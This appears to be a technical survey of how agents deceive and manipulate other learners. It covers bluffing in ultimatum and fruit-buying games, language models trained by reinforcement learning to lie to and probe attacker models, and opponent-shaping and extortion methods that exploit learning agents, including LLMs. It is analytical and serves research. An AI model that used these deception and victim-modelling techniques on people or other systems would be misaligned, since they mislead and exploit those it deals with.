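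These percentages compare the deceiver's earnings with what a deceived receiver expected. They don't show how much the receiver would have earned if it had known what the sender wanted. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), a related study of the same game, gives some idea of this. In that study, a level-0 receiver facing an undisguised threshold sender kept refusing offers until they stopped rising, after about six rounds. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 raised its offers to an even split. The receiver gave up several rounds of income, but the later offers it received were much better than those a deceived receiver gets.

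### When a belief counts as false

Alon and colleagues define a false belief by comparing probabilities. Write θ† for the deceiver's true type, θ* for some other type, and hₜ for the history up to round t. The deceiver has given the victim a false belief if, in every round t of some stretch of the game,

P(θ* | hₜ) ≥ P(θ† | hₜ)

This condition is quite easy to meet as a test for deception, because the victim doesn't have to be certain of anything. A tie is enough, so a victim that knows nothing and gives every type the same probability satisfies it. The condition also holds for any sender deeper than the victim can represent, even an honest one, because the victim always gives such a sender's true type a probability of zero. The definition therefore relies mostly on its other conditions, on the deceiver's gain and the victim's loss, to separate deception from ignorance. Alon and colleagues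 make a more informative comparison in the ultimatum game by checking whether the receiver thinks "random" more probable than the threshold types, one of which correctly describes what the deceiver wants.

### The buyer who takes the wrong fruit

The deceptive sender needs several rounds to profit from its false signal, but in another model one misleading choice is enough. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulate a buyer and a seller who meet once, in three stages:

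1. The buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. Its payoff is the value it places on the fruit minus the distance walked.
2. The seller, who saw the choice and knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes, sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer buys one fruit at that price, and its payoff is the fruit's value minus the price.

The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller's payoff is the price of the fruit it sells.

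Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. We ignore the small amount of randomness in the buyer's choices. A level −1 buyer takes the orange, which gives it 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, whereas the apple would give it −0.5. A level-0 seller reasons that nobody would walk so far for an orange worth less than 9 to them, so it prices the orange just below 9. The buyer gains a little over 0.5 on the purchase, for a total of about 1.

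A level-1 buyer foresees this and takes the apple, accepting a loss of 0.5 to hide how much it wants the orange. The seller now concludes only that the apple is worth at least 1 to the buyer, and its best price for both fruits is about 5. The buyer then gets the orange for about 5 and gains 4.5, for a total gain of about 4.

At medium distances, the buyer's deception is subtler. If the apple is 7 steps away, an honest buyer takes it whenever it is worth more than 7, while the level-1 buyer takes it only when it is worth more than about 7.5. A seller who assumes the buyer is honest then slightly overestimates how much the buyer likes oranges and charges too little for the apple.

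A level-2 seller knows about these tricks. When the apple is very close, the seller expects the buyer to take it whatever their tastes, so it learns nothing from the choice and prices both fruits equally. When a buyer walks a long way for an apple, the seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer prefers apples, because a level-1 buyer would normally have feigned interest in the nearby orange. Alon and colleagues call this scepticism and measure it by how far the seller's beliefs shift after it sees the choice. A sceptical seller can avoid being misled, but it still can't learn what the buyer didn't reveal.

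A level-3 buyer, which plans around the sceptical seller, can manage only small deceptions, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away. Each extra level of depth therefore seems to help a deceiver less, at least in games as simple as this one, and it takes much more computation. If there are M possible models of the other agent, an agent at level k has to solve Mᵏ planning problems. With three models, that is 3 problems at level 1 and 27 at level 3.

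### Is this white-box access?

Alon and colleagues class these deceptions as white-box because the deceiver simulates the victim's reasoning. One objection is that the deceiver does not observe that reasoning. In the ultimatum game, the sender sees only whether the receiver accepts or refuses, which is the lowest level of access, and its simulation of the receiver may be wrong.

In these experiments, however, the simulation has little room for error. Alon and colleagues state in the paranoia study that the receiver starts by giving every type the same probability, and that both players know this. Both players also see every action, and the sender knows the rule by which the receiver updates its beliefs. The sender can therefore calculate those beliefs after every round as accurately as if it had read them from the receiver's memory. It also knows the temperature of the receiver's choices.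 It has to infer only the receiver's threshold, the smallest share worth accepting, which is either 0 or 0.35.

This sender has most of what white-box access would give it, but only because the experimenters supplied a true description of the victim. With a person, it would have to guess that description. The guess would serve the same purpose as a learner model, but it would come from a theory of how people reason instead of from records. With a theory, the sender needs much less interaction because it can start deceiving with its first offer. If the theory does not fit the victim, however, the sender has only black-box access and a strong assumption about how the victim reasons.

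As in the bandit task, the victim's adaptation does not hinder the deceiver, as long as the victim (here the receiver or seller) revises its beliefs as the deceiver predicts.

### When the deceiver is wrong about its victim

A small error about the victim's starting beliefs can spoil the deception. Suppose the sender thinks the receiver considers all three types equally likely, but the receiver gives random senders a probability of only 5%. The sender opens with an offer of 0.4, expecting to raise the receiver's belief in a random sender to 80%, but it rises only to 29%. The receiver still thinks it is probably facing a threshold sender, so it has good reason to refuse the offer and wait for a better one.

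A deceiver that underestimates its victim's depth of reasoning can end up losing to it. In a second game in Alon and colleagues' paper, which is zero-sum, one player knows which of two payoff tables is in force, and the other has to infer it from the first player's moves. An informed player at level 1 pretends that the wrong table is in force. A level-0 opponent believes this and picks an option that loses it 4 points a round. But a level-2 opponent recognises the bluff, identifies the true table, and picks an option that wins 2 points a round from the bluffer. The bluffer can represent only a level-0 opponent, so it attributes the surprising replies to chance and keeps bluffing.

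An agent can also do worse by overestimating the other agent's depth. The paranoia study includes a level-2 receiver that deceives senders by pretending to have a high threshold to get better offers. This works against some level-1 senders. But when the receiver meets a simple threshold sender at level −1, it misreads the very low opening offers. It expects threshold senders to pose as random ones and make a fairly generous first offer, so it concludes that a sender who first offers nothing really is random. It then accepts most offers. The sender raises its offers only after a refusal, so it has no reason to improve them, and the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

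Noise in the players' choices makes the victim harder to deceive. When Alon and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.01 to 1, making those choices much more random, the level-0 receiver could barely identify even an honest sender's type. It still tended to mistake the deceiver for a random sender, but with less confidence. The deception works best when players' actions reveal what they want, because the victim can then draw firm conclusions from them.

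All the victims in these studies are simulated, so they either reason exactly as the deceiver's model says or differ from it in ways the researchers chose. Real people may not keep to one depth of reasoning. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* argues that tests of a fixed mentalising strategy may miss an important part of real social life, where people deal with partners who constantly change their strategies. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon reports that the work uncovered two major problems, which are having the correct model of the other agent and matching one's depth to the opponent and the situation. Alon also doubts that people build a computational model of everyone they meet.

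### What one victim's beliefs are worth

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on what a deceiver gains from knowing a particular victim's beliefs in *Playing Along*. They had language models deceive other language models, and in one test varied only whether the deceiver knew what its victim believed.

The deceiver in the study protects a secret, such as which division, department and team of a company an employee called Diana works in. The victim is an attacker who tries to extract the secret in conversation. Both know the company's structure, and in about two thirds of the test scenarios the attacker also knows part of the answer, such as Diana's division. The deceiver succeeds if the attacker ends the conversation satisfied with a wrong answer and without any new true information.

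The deceiver does not know what the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows that Diana works in Operations and the deceiver says she is on a team in another division, the attacker catches the lie. The attacker keeps a trust score that starts at 5. It lowers the score when it notices inconsistencies or evasions, and ends the conversation when the score reaches zero.

Xiao and colleagues then added the attacker's true prior knowledge to the deceiver's prompt and changed nothing else. The table shows how often the deceiver fooled an attacker played by Gemini 3 Flash.

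| Deceiver | Without the attacker's prior knowledge | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, all scenarios | 58.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, all scenarios | 37.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, where the attacker knew part of the answer | 16.7% | 59.4% |

These are large gains from a small amount of access. The deceiver saw only what the attacker knew at the start of the conversation, not the attacker's weights or its thoughts during the conversation. Gemini 3 Pro needed little else to succeed. Without this information, it had correctly identified the attacker's prior knowledge in just under half of conversations. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, still failed about a third of the time with the information, so a deceiver also needs some skill to use what it knows.

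A deceiver can also learn to find out the victim's beliefs for itself. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correctly estimating the prior knowledge of an attacker, here the victim. Its success at fooling attackers who knew part of the answer still rose from 13.2% to 40.6%. Rewarding it only for fooling the attacker also improved its estimates, from 36% correct to 49%. The trained models learned to ask questions that revealed what the attacker knew. This probing takes time, and conversations with the model trained to estimate beliefs averaged 4.7 turns, compared with 3.1 for a version trained to imitate its own successful conversations. The deceiver also has to ask without sounding evasive, since the attacker may stop trusting it before it has learned enough.

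The victim can make probing less useful by lying about what it knows. Xiao and colleagues tested an attacker that knew it might be deceived and pretended to have knowledge it lacked. Against this attacker, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were right only 25% of the time, and its overall success fell from 57.8% to 28%. But bluffing is not a reliable defence against every deceiver. The Qwen model that they had trained only to fool attackers did better against the bluffer (45.8%) than against the ordinary attacker (34.4%) when each attacker knew part of the answer.

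Knowing the victim's beliefs matters here because the victim can check the lie against them. In an early version of the task, the two models had no shared knowledge of the company, so the deceiver could invent places and teams that the attacker could not rule out. In that version, Gemini 3 Pro fooled the attacker every time without knowing anything about the attacker's beliefs. A deceiver may therefore need very little access to a victim who knows nothing about the subject.

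The attackers' beliefs in this experiment were also unusually easy to supply, because the researchers had written them as a short list of facts. Nobody can supply a person's beliefs as a list like this. Age, job or political leanings may hint at what someone believes, but a deceiver would have to infer the rest and might get it wrong.

### Persuasion without deception

Information about a person's beliefs is just as useful to someone who tells them the truth. A doctor who knows that a patient is worried about side effects can start with the evidence on side effects. Fitting persuasion to the listener in this way need not give them any false belief.

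*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* gives a definition that helps to separate the two. A person lies if they say something they believe to be untrue, intending someone else to believe it. By this definition, the doctor is not lying. The buyer who takes the apple is not lying either, because it makes no statement, although it means to mislead the seller.

A trial that gives only some persuaders personal data about their audience can measure how much the data help to change minds, but a larger change of mind is not by itself evidence of deception. To find out whether the data made people easier to deceive, researchers would also have to check whether the persuaders' claims were false or misleading, and whether the audience held more false beliefs afterwards.

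## Shaping a victim that learns by gradient steps

A bluff influences what the victim concludes during a game. If the victim also learns between games, a deceiver can try to influence how the victim plays the next one. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and they call an agent that does it a shaper.

The usual victim is a naive learner. After each batch of games, it moves its parameters in the direction that would have raised its own payoff, assuming that its opponent will go on playing as before. Write θ¹ and θ² for the parameters of the shaper and the victim, and V¹ and V² for their expected payoffs. The victim's update is

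θ² ← θ² + η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

where ∇₂ lists the slopes with respect to the victim's parameters and η is the step size. V² depends on θ¹ as well as θ², so the shaper's play partly determines which way the victim moves.

### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this dependence into an algorithm, LOLA. A naive learner in the shaper's place would try to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), its payoff against the victim as it is now. LOLA raises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), the payoff after the victim has taken its next step, Δθ². If that step is small,

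V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹

The added term multiplies the victim's step by the shaper's sensitivity to the victim's parameters. It is positive when the victim is about to move in a direction that benefits the shaper. Since Δθ² = η∇₂V², the shaper can work out how its own parameters affect the victim's step, and its update becomes

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

where δ is the shaper's step size. The first term after θ¹ is ordinary learning. The second does the shaping, and its last factor, ∇₁∇₂V², measures how much the victim's slopes change when the shaper changes its play. (Foerster and colleagues treat ∇₂V¹ as a constant when they differentiate, because they want only the effect on the victim's step.)

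To calculate this update, the shaper needs the victim's parameters θ², payoffs V², learning rule and step size η. *COLA* (2022) points out that η in this formula is an assumption about the victim's learning rate, which may be wrong. It also notes that LOLA misjudges any victim that is not a naive learner.

### One step on a tandem

A small game from Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, shows the update at work. Two riders sit on a tandem, facing in opposite directions. The shaper pedals forwards with force x and the victim with force y, and negative numbers mean pedalling backwards. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but both suffer if they push against each other:

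V¹ = 2x − (x + y)²

V² = 2y − (x + y)²

Suppose x and y are both 0.5, so both payoffs are 0. The shaper's slope is 2 − 2(x + y) = 0, and the victim's slope is also 0. Two naive learners would therefore stay where they are.

A LOLA shaper moves away from this point. Its payoff falls by 2 for each unit of force the victim adds, so ∇₂V¹ = −2. The victim's slope falls by 2 for each unit of force the shaper adds, so ∇₁∇₂V² = −2. If both step sizes are 0.1, the shaping term is 0.1 × 0.1 × (−2) × (−2) = 0.04, and the shaper raises its force x from 0.5 to 0.54. The victim's slope is now 2 − 2 × 1.04 = −0.08, so the victim lowers its force y by 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008.

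| | x | y | Shaper's payoff | Victim's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the shaper's step | 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.002 | −0.082 |
| After the victim's step | 0.54 | 0.492 | 0.015 | −0.081 |

The shaper's step lowers its own payoff slightly at first and raises it only after the victim responds. The victim responds sensibly, making the best of a worse situation. But if the two keep taking turns, the shaper's payoff eventually rises by about 0.05 a round and the victim's falls by the same amount, even though each step the victim takes raises its own payoff.

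If the victim were frozen at 0.5, the same shaper would keep pushing until x reached 0.75, and its payoff would drop to −0.06. This shaper needs a victim that learns, unlike the adversarial policies in Go, which needed one that stayed fixed while they trained.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most research on shaping uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Foerster and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A player's parameters are five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

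The table gives average payoffs per round when the players calculate their gradients exactly. "Second-order LOLA" is a shaper that models its opponent as a LOLA learner.

| Players | First player | Second player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Two naive learners end up in permanent defection. When a LOLA player faces a naive learner, both do better than two naive learners would, though the LOLA player gains more. It is therefore hard to say that the naive learner, as the victim, has lost anything.

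Two LOLA players usually learn tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They did so in 81% of runs, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. Each LOLA player learns, out of self-interest, to make cooperation the more rewarding choice for the other.

Foerster and colleagues also tried LOLA without access to the opponent's parameters. The shaper estimates the parameter values that make the opponent's recorded actions most probable, and keeps refitting them to recent data as the opponent learns. This is a simpler learner model than the one Dezfouli and colleagues fitted to people, because it estimates only how the opponent plays now and assumes its learning rule.

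They tested this version in the Coin Game, where a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins of both colours. A player gets a point for any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Pairs of naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. Pairs of LOLA players took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them, so estimation preserved only part of the cooperation. The estimated parameters can't match the real ones exactly, because different arrangements of a neural network's weights can produce the same behaviour. Both players were shapers learning to cooperate, so the result is not direct evidence of how well estimation would work for a shaper exploiting a naive victim.

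### Two shapers on one tandem

LOLA can go wrong when its opponent is also a shaper. In the tandem game, each rider pushes forwards, expecting the other to give way, and neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". With a step size of 0.1, the total force x + y settles at 4/3 and the riders' payoffs average −4/9. Both would have done better as naive learners, whose total force settles at 1 and whose payoffs average 0.

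Removing the shaping term gives an older method, LookAhead, which predicts the opponent's next step but doesn't try to influence it. LookAhead leaves the riders in peace when x + y = 1, but it mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1 that it recalculates at every step:

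- If shaping and LookAhead point in compatible directions, p can be as high as 1. If they conflict, p shrinks until the combined step no longer opposes LookAhead.
- When the players' slopes are close to zero, p shrinks towards zero too, so the shaper stops pushing once neither player has an immediate reason to move.

SOS provably converges to a stable resting point if it starts close enough to one and the step size is small enough. In experiments, it matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and averaged 0 in the tandem game.

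The remedy also protects some victims, because the push that makes LOLA unstable against another shaper also exploits a naive learner. In the worked example, both slopes are zero at the start, so p is also zero. An SOS shaper would therefore leave x at 0.5, and the naive victim would lose nothing.

### A whole learning run as one episode

LOLA looks only one step ahead, and it has to differentiate through the victim's learning rule. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, remove both limits with a method they call M-FOS. It treats everything the victim learns, from its random starting point onwards, as a single long game:

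1. Start a new victim with random parameters.
2. Play one episode of the ordinary game. The victim then updates itself by its own learning rule, and the shaper chooses how to play the next episode.
3. Repeat this 100 times and add up the shaper's payoffs.
4. Adjust the shaper to raise that total, and begin again with a new victim.

Lu and colleagues make the adjustment with ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. Neither method needs a formula for how the victim learns. Gleave and colleagues made a frozen victim part of the deceiver's environment, and M-FOS does the same with a victim that learns. The victim's parameters become part of the environment's state, and its learning rule becomes one of the fixed rules by which that state changes.

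The table shows average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same scoring as before.

| Opponent | M-FOS | The opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

This is full exploitation, because both victims would have done better by always defecting and never learning, which guarantees an average of at least −2. Against the naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the victim cooperates. It then alternates between outright defection and a harsh policy that still gives the victim a reason to cooperate. Because the victim learns in small steps, M-FOS has already switched policies by the time the victim begins to adjust.

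A victim can be exploited even if it doesn't learn by small steps. Lu and colleagues also built a victim that sees the shaper's next policy in advance and calculates the best reply to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against this victim by learning a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion, which the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The extortioner links the two payoffs so that whenever the victim increases its own, the extortioner gains more. Cooperating is still the victim's best reply, so a good learner will learn to cooperate.

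M-FOS was less dependable against LOLA. The −0.73 comes from the version trained with a genetic algorithm. The version trained by reinforcement learning roughly tied, scoring −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. LOLA beat M-FOS at chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 if they crash. LOLA was usually committed to driving straight after a single update, and M-FOS had to start with a random policy, so it was too late to stop LOLA. M-FOS won when it could also choose its first policy. When two LOLA players faced each other, they crashed so often that they averaged −86.

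M-FOS needs many victims to train on. In matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in batches of 4,096 runs, each containing 100 updates of the victim. One batch therefore takes about 410,000 updates, from victims that all start afresh and learn in the same way. A deceiver can't restart a person or a company's trading program, so it would have to practise on imitations and hope that the real victim learned as they did. M-FOS also has no guarantee against an unfamiliar kind of learner. By contrast, theorists have proved what certain other strategies can earn against any no-regret learner, one whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight.

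### Does shaping need white-box access?

Alon and colleagues, citing Letcher and colleagues, class opponent shaping as white-box because it alters the victim's policy gradients, the slopes that determine the victim's updates. LOLA fits this label because it needs the victim's parameters, payoffs, learning rule and step size.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a review, correctly emphasises that M-FOS needs no white-box access to the opponent's learning rule. In the matrix games, however, M-FOS did read the victim's parameters, the five probabilities, before every episode. The Coin Game is a better test of whether black-box access is enough, because there M-FOS saw only how the victim had played in earlier episodes, which is black-box access by the usual definition. The victim was a neural network that learned by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. M-FOS scored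 44.3 and the victim −24.6, while two such victims playing each other averaged 4.3, so M-FOS was able to shape the victim with this access.

The phrase "altering the victim's policy gradients" can also mean two things. On the tandem, the shaper changed the victim's slope from 0 to −0.08 by pedalling harder, and the victim calculated the new slope correctly from its experience. An insider who controlled the victim's training could instead replace the slope with any number, whatever the shaper did.

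This difference affects both what the deceiver gives up and how an owner can defend the victim. Suppose the deceiver wants the victim to lower y from 0.5 to 0.4 in one step, which takes a slope of −1. The insider types in −1 and loses no payoff. The shaper has to raise x to 1, which gives it a payoff of −0.25 until the victim responds. It can also produce only the slopes that some way of pedalling would produce. An owner can keep insiders out by locking down the training code, but this does nothing against a shaper. To stop a shaper, the owner would have to control which experience the victim learns from.

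LOLA and M-FOS both work by changing the victim's experience, but they require different amounts of information. LOLA is therefore more accurately classed as white-box, because of the information it reads, and M-FOS in the Coin Game as black-box. Only the insider's method should be classed as direct interference with learning.

Black-box shaping, like the manipulation of people in the bandit task, depends on a victim that adapts consistently. But Alon and colleagues' premise about the amount of interaction is harder to meet here, because the deceiver needs enough complete learning runs, each containing many games.

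### Shaping between language models

LOLA is impractical for language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) note that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a model with a thousand times as many parameters would need a million times as much computation. Black-box shaping avoids this problem.

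*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts the idea behind M-FOS to language models. Both players were copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and each move was a single word or letter. The victim received the rules and the last pair of moves, and it updated its weights by PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, but it had no access to the victim's weights. It updated only every five episodes, so each of its updates covered several of the victim's.

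| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

All payoffs in this version of the prisoner's dilemma are zero or more, and each player gets 1 for mutual defection. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady while the victim kept cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. By the end, the victim was cooperating with a player that almost always defected. Perhaps the victim no longer tried defection often enough to learn that it gave a higher payoff.

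The running count did not explain the shaper's success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a similar summary to an ordinary learner, it failed to shape its opponent. However, they evaluated each shaper against the same victim it had trained with. The near-perfect scores were therefore measured at the end of a successful manipulation, and it is unclear how the shaper would do against a learner it had not trained with.

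How a victim fares under shaping depends heavily on the shaper's own payoffs. In the stag hunt, where hunting stag pays best but only if both players do it, and hunting hare is safe, shaping helped both players. Naive pairs settled for hare in 90% of runs, while pairs with a shaper consistently hunted stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff. The victim's average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86, even though its payoff for each outcome stayed the same.

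Piche and colleagues deliberately trained language models to shape for cooperation. They first found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy, and that the greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, when it used little reasoning. They then turned to Advantage Alignment, a method from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, who prove that earlier shaping methods implicitly do the same thing. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out than the player could expect on average. Ordinary training makes an action at time t more or less likely according to the player's own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

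A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where A² is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ, which is below 1, gives recent moves more weight. If things have been going well for the player, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help the other side. If they have been going badly, it favours actions that hurt the other side. The result is a player that rewards good treatment and punishes bad.

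This training requires the other player's rewards, but the finished model uses only what any player can observe. Piche and colleagues froze one such model and let a naive learner train against it. The learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. So a shaper may need privileged access only while it trains, and afterwards it can influence a learner without further updates to itself.

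### Frozen weights that still adapt

In all these experiments, the victim learned by changing its weights. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a victim with frozen weights can also be vulnerable to shaping if it adapts to what has happened so far in the game. The players were small sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, and each received the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma as input.

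They first trained a player against a wide range of simple fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze its weights and trained a new player against it. The new player learned extortion. Because the frozen player still adapted to its opponent during a game, the new player could push it into cooperating on unfair terms.

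When Weis and colleagues trained two of these extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports a similar sequence with victims that learn by changing their weights. Its agents learn to extort naive learners and then cooperate when they meet each other. Adapting during the game seems essential to this cooperation. When Weis and colleagues told the players at the start whom they were facing, leaving them nothing to work out, they fell back into mutual defection.

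A deceiver can influence a victim like this because it adapts, and can practise against it indefinitely because its weights stay the same. The fresh runs that make M-FOS demanding are also easy to get, because the victim returns to its starting state whenever a new game begins. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations resets in the same way.

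## Exploiting learning algorithms, known and unknown

M-FOS and ShapeLLM learn by trial and error to exploit one particular learner. Game theorists have instead asked what a deceiver can earn against every learner of a given kind. Their proofs quantify how much a deceiver gains from knowing the victim's algorithm.

### Regret and swap regret

A victim's regret is what the best single action would have earned over the whole game, minus what the victim did earn. Write rₜ(i) for what action i would have paid in round t, and iₜ for the action the victim took. After T rounds the regret is

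R(T) = maxᵢ Σₜ rₜ(i) − Σₜ rₜ(iₜ)

A no-regret learner's regret R(T) grows more slowly than T whatever its opponent does, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The fast learner in the earlier example with options A and B is not a no-regret learner, because its regret rose by an average of 0.3 per round for as long as the deceiver alternated stings and bait.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It allows a different replacement for each action, such as "whenever I played Right, I should have played Middle". If π is a rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one, then

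S(T) = max over π of Σₜ rₜ(π(iₜ)) − Σₜ rₜ(iₜ)

A no-swap-regret learner keeps S(T) growing more slowly than T.

### What a deceiver can secure

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out what these guarantees imply for an opponent who knows the victim's payoffs. The table below is their example, with one small entry fixed at 0.1. The deceiver picks the row, the victim picks the column, and each cell lists the deceiver's payoff first.

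| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value V is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first, when the other player sees the commitment and makes the best reply. Suppose the deceiver commits to playing Bottom with probability p. The victim then expects 0.1 − 1.1p from Left, 2p − 1 from Middle and 0 from Right. Its best reply is Left if p is below 1/11, Right between 1/11 and 1/2, and Middle above 1/2. The deceiver earns 0 against Left, 4p − 2 against Right and −2 against Middle, so V is 0.

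Deng and colleagues prove that a deceiver can get as close as it likes to V per round against any no-regret learner in a long enough game, by playing its Stackelberg strategy every round. It doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the victim uses. If the deceiver always plays Top, each round in which the victim doesn't play Left adds at least 0.1 to the victim's regret. If that regret is at most 2√T after T rounds, the victim can play something other than Left in at most 2,000 of 10,000 rounds, or 20%, and in at most 2% of a million rounds.

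The proof's one condition on the game is that the victim has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always equals or beats. When two replies are equally good for the victim, this condition lets the deceiver make the reply it wants strictly better by making a small change to its strategy, which lowers its own payoff only slightly.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

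Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. Deng and colleagues show that a deceiver can sometimes earn much more than V against such a learner. In the game in the table, the deceiver plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. A simplified example has 1,000 rounds and a victim that always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far.

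| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | The victim's next choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (game over) |

For 450 rounds, the victim plays Right against Bottom, which gives the deceiver 2 each time. Middle would be the better reply, but its total is still recovering from the first half of the game. The deceiver averages 0.9 a round, although V is 0.

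The victim finishes with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned it more, so its regret is also 0. But if it had played Middle whenever it played Right, it would have earned 450 more, so its swap regret is 450. In a longer game of the same shape, the swap regret would grow in proportion to the game's length.

The deceiver can carry out this plan without watching the victim, like the open-loop adversary in the go/no-go task. The totals in the victim's memory depend only on the deceiver's own moves and the victim's payoffs, so a deceiver that knows the payoffs can calculate them. The same plan works against any mean-based algorithm, including the standard algorithms multiplicative weights and EXP3. Finding the best plan for an arbitrary game is harder, and Deng and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

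The deceiver can't average more than V against a no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds where the victim played Right, the deceiver chose Top and Bottom in some proportion. If Right were clearly a poor reply to that proportion, the victim would have swap regret, so Right must be close to a best reply. By definition, the deceiver can't earn more than V when the victim makes a best reply to a mixture of the deceiver's actions. The same argument applies to the victim's other columns.

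The cap also holds for ordinary no-regret learners in constant-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses. It holds too when the victim has only two actions, because regret and swap regret then impose the same requirement.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows how to calculate the most that a deceiver could earn against any no-regret learner. The calculation is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For the table above, the limit is about 1.05 a round.

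| Victim | Deceiver's average payoff in a long game |
| --- | --- |
| Any no-swap-regret learner | at most 0 |
| Mean-based learner, with half Top and then half Bottom | about 0.9 |
| Any no-regret learner | at most about 1.05 |

In every game, some no-regret algorithm lets the deceiver reach the limit, but Brown and colleagues had to construct it specially. It follows a prearranged schedule of moves, which the deceiver would have to know, and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from the schedule too often. The deceiver cannot always reach the limit against common algorithms. In some games, it can get no more than V against a mean-based learner, even though the limit is higher.

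### When the victim's payoffs are unknown

The caps apply whatever the deceiver knows. But to secure V, or to exploit a mean-based learner as above, the deceiver needs to know the victim's payoffs. Brown and colleagues point out that earlier strategies depended on the deceiver already knowing them, and then consider a deceiver that knows only its own payoffs.

This deceiver has to learn which mixtures of its actions lead to which replies. In the table, that means finding the two thresholds, p = 1/11 and p = 1/2. If the victim made its best reply at once, the deceiver could find each threshold to within 0.01 in about seven queries by repeatedly halving the range. Games with more actions have more boundaries to find, but the number of queries stays manageable as long as no reply is best for only a tiny share of mixtures. If Left were best only when p was below one in a million, a deceiver could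 easily miss it.

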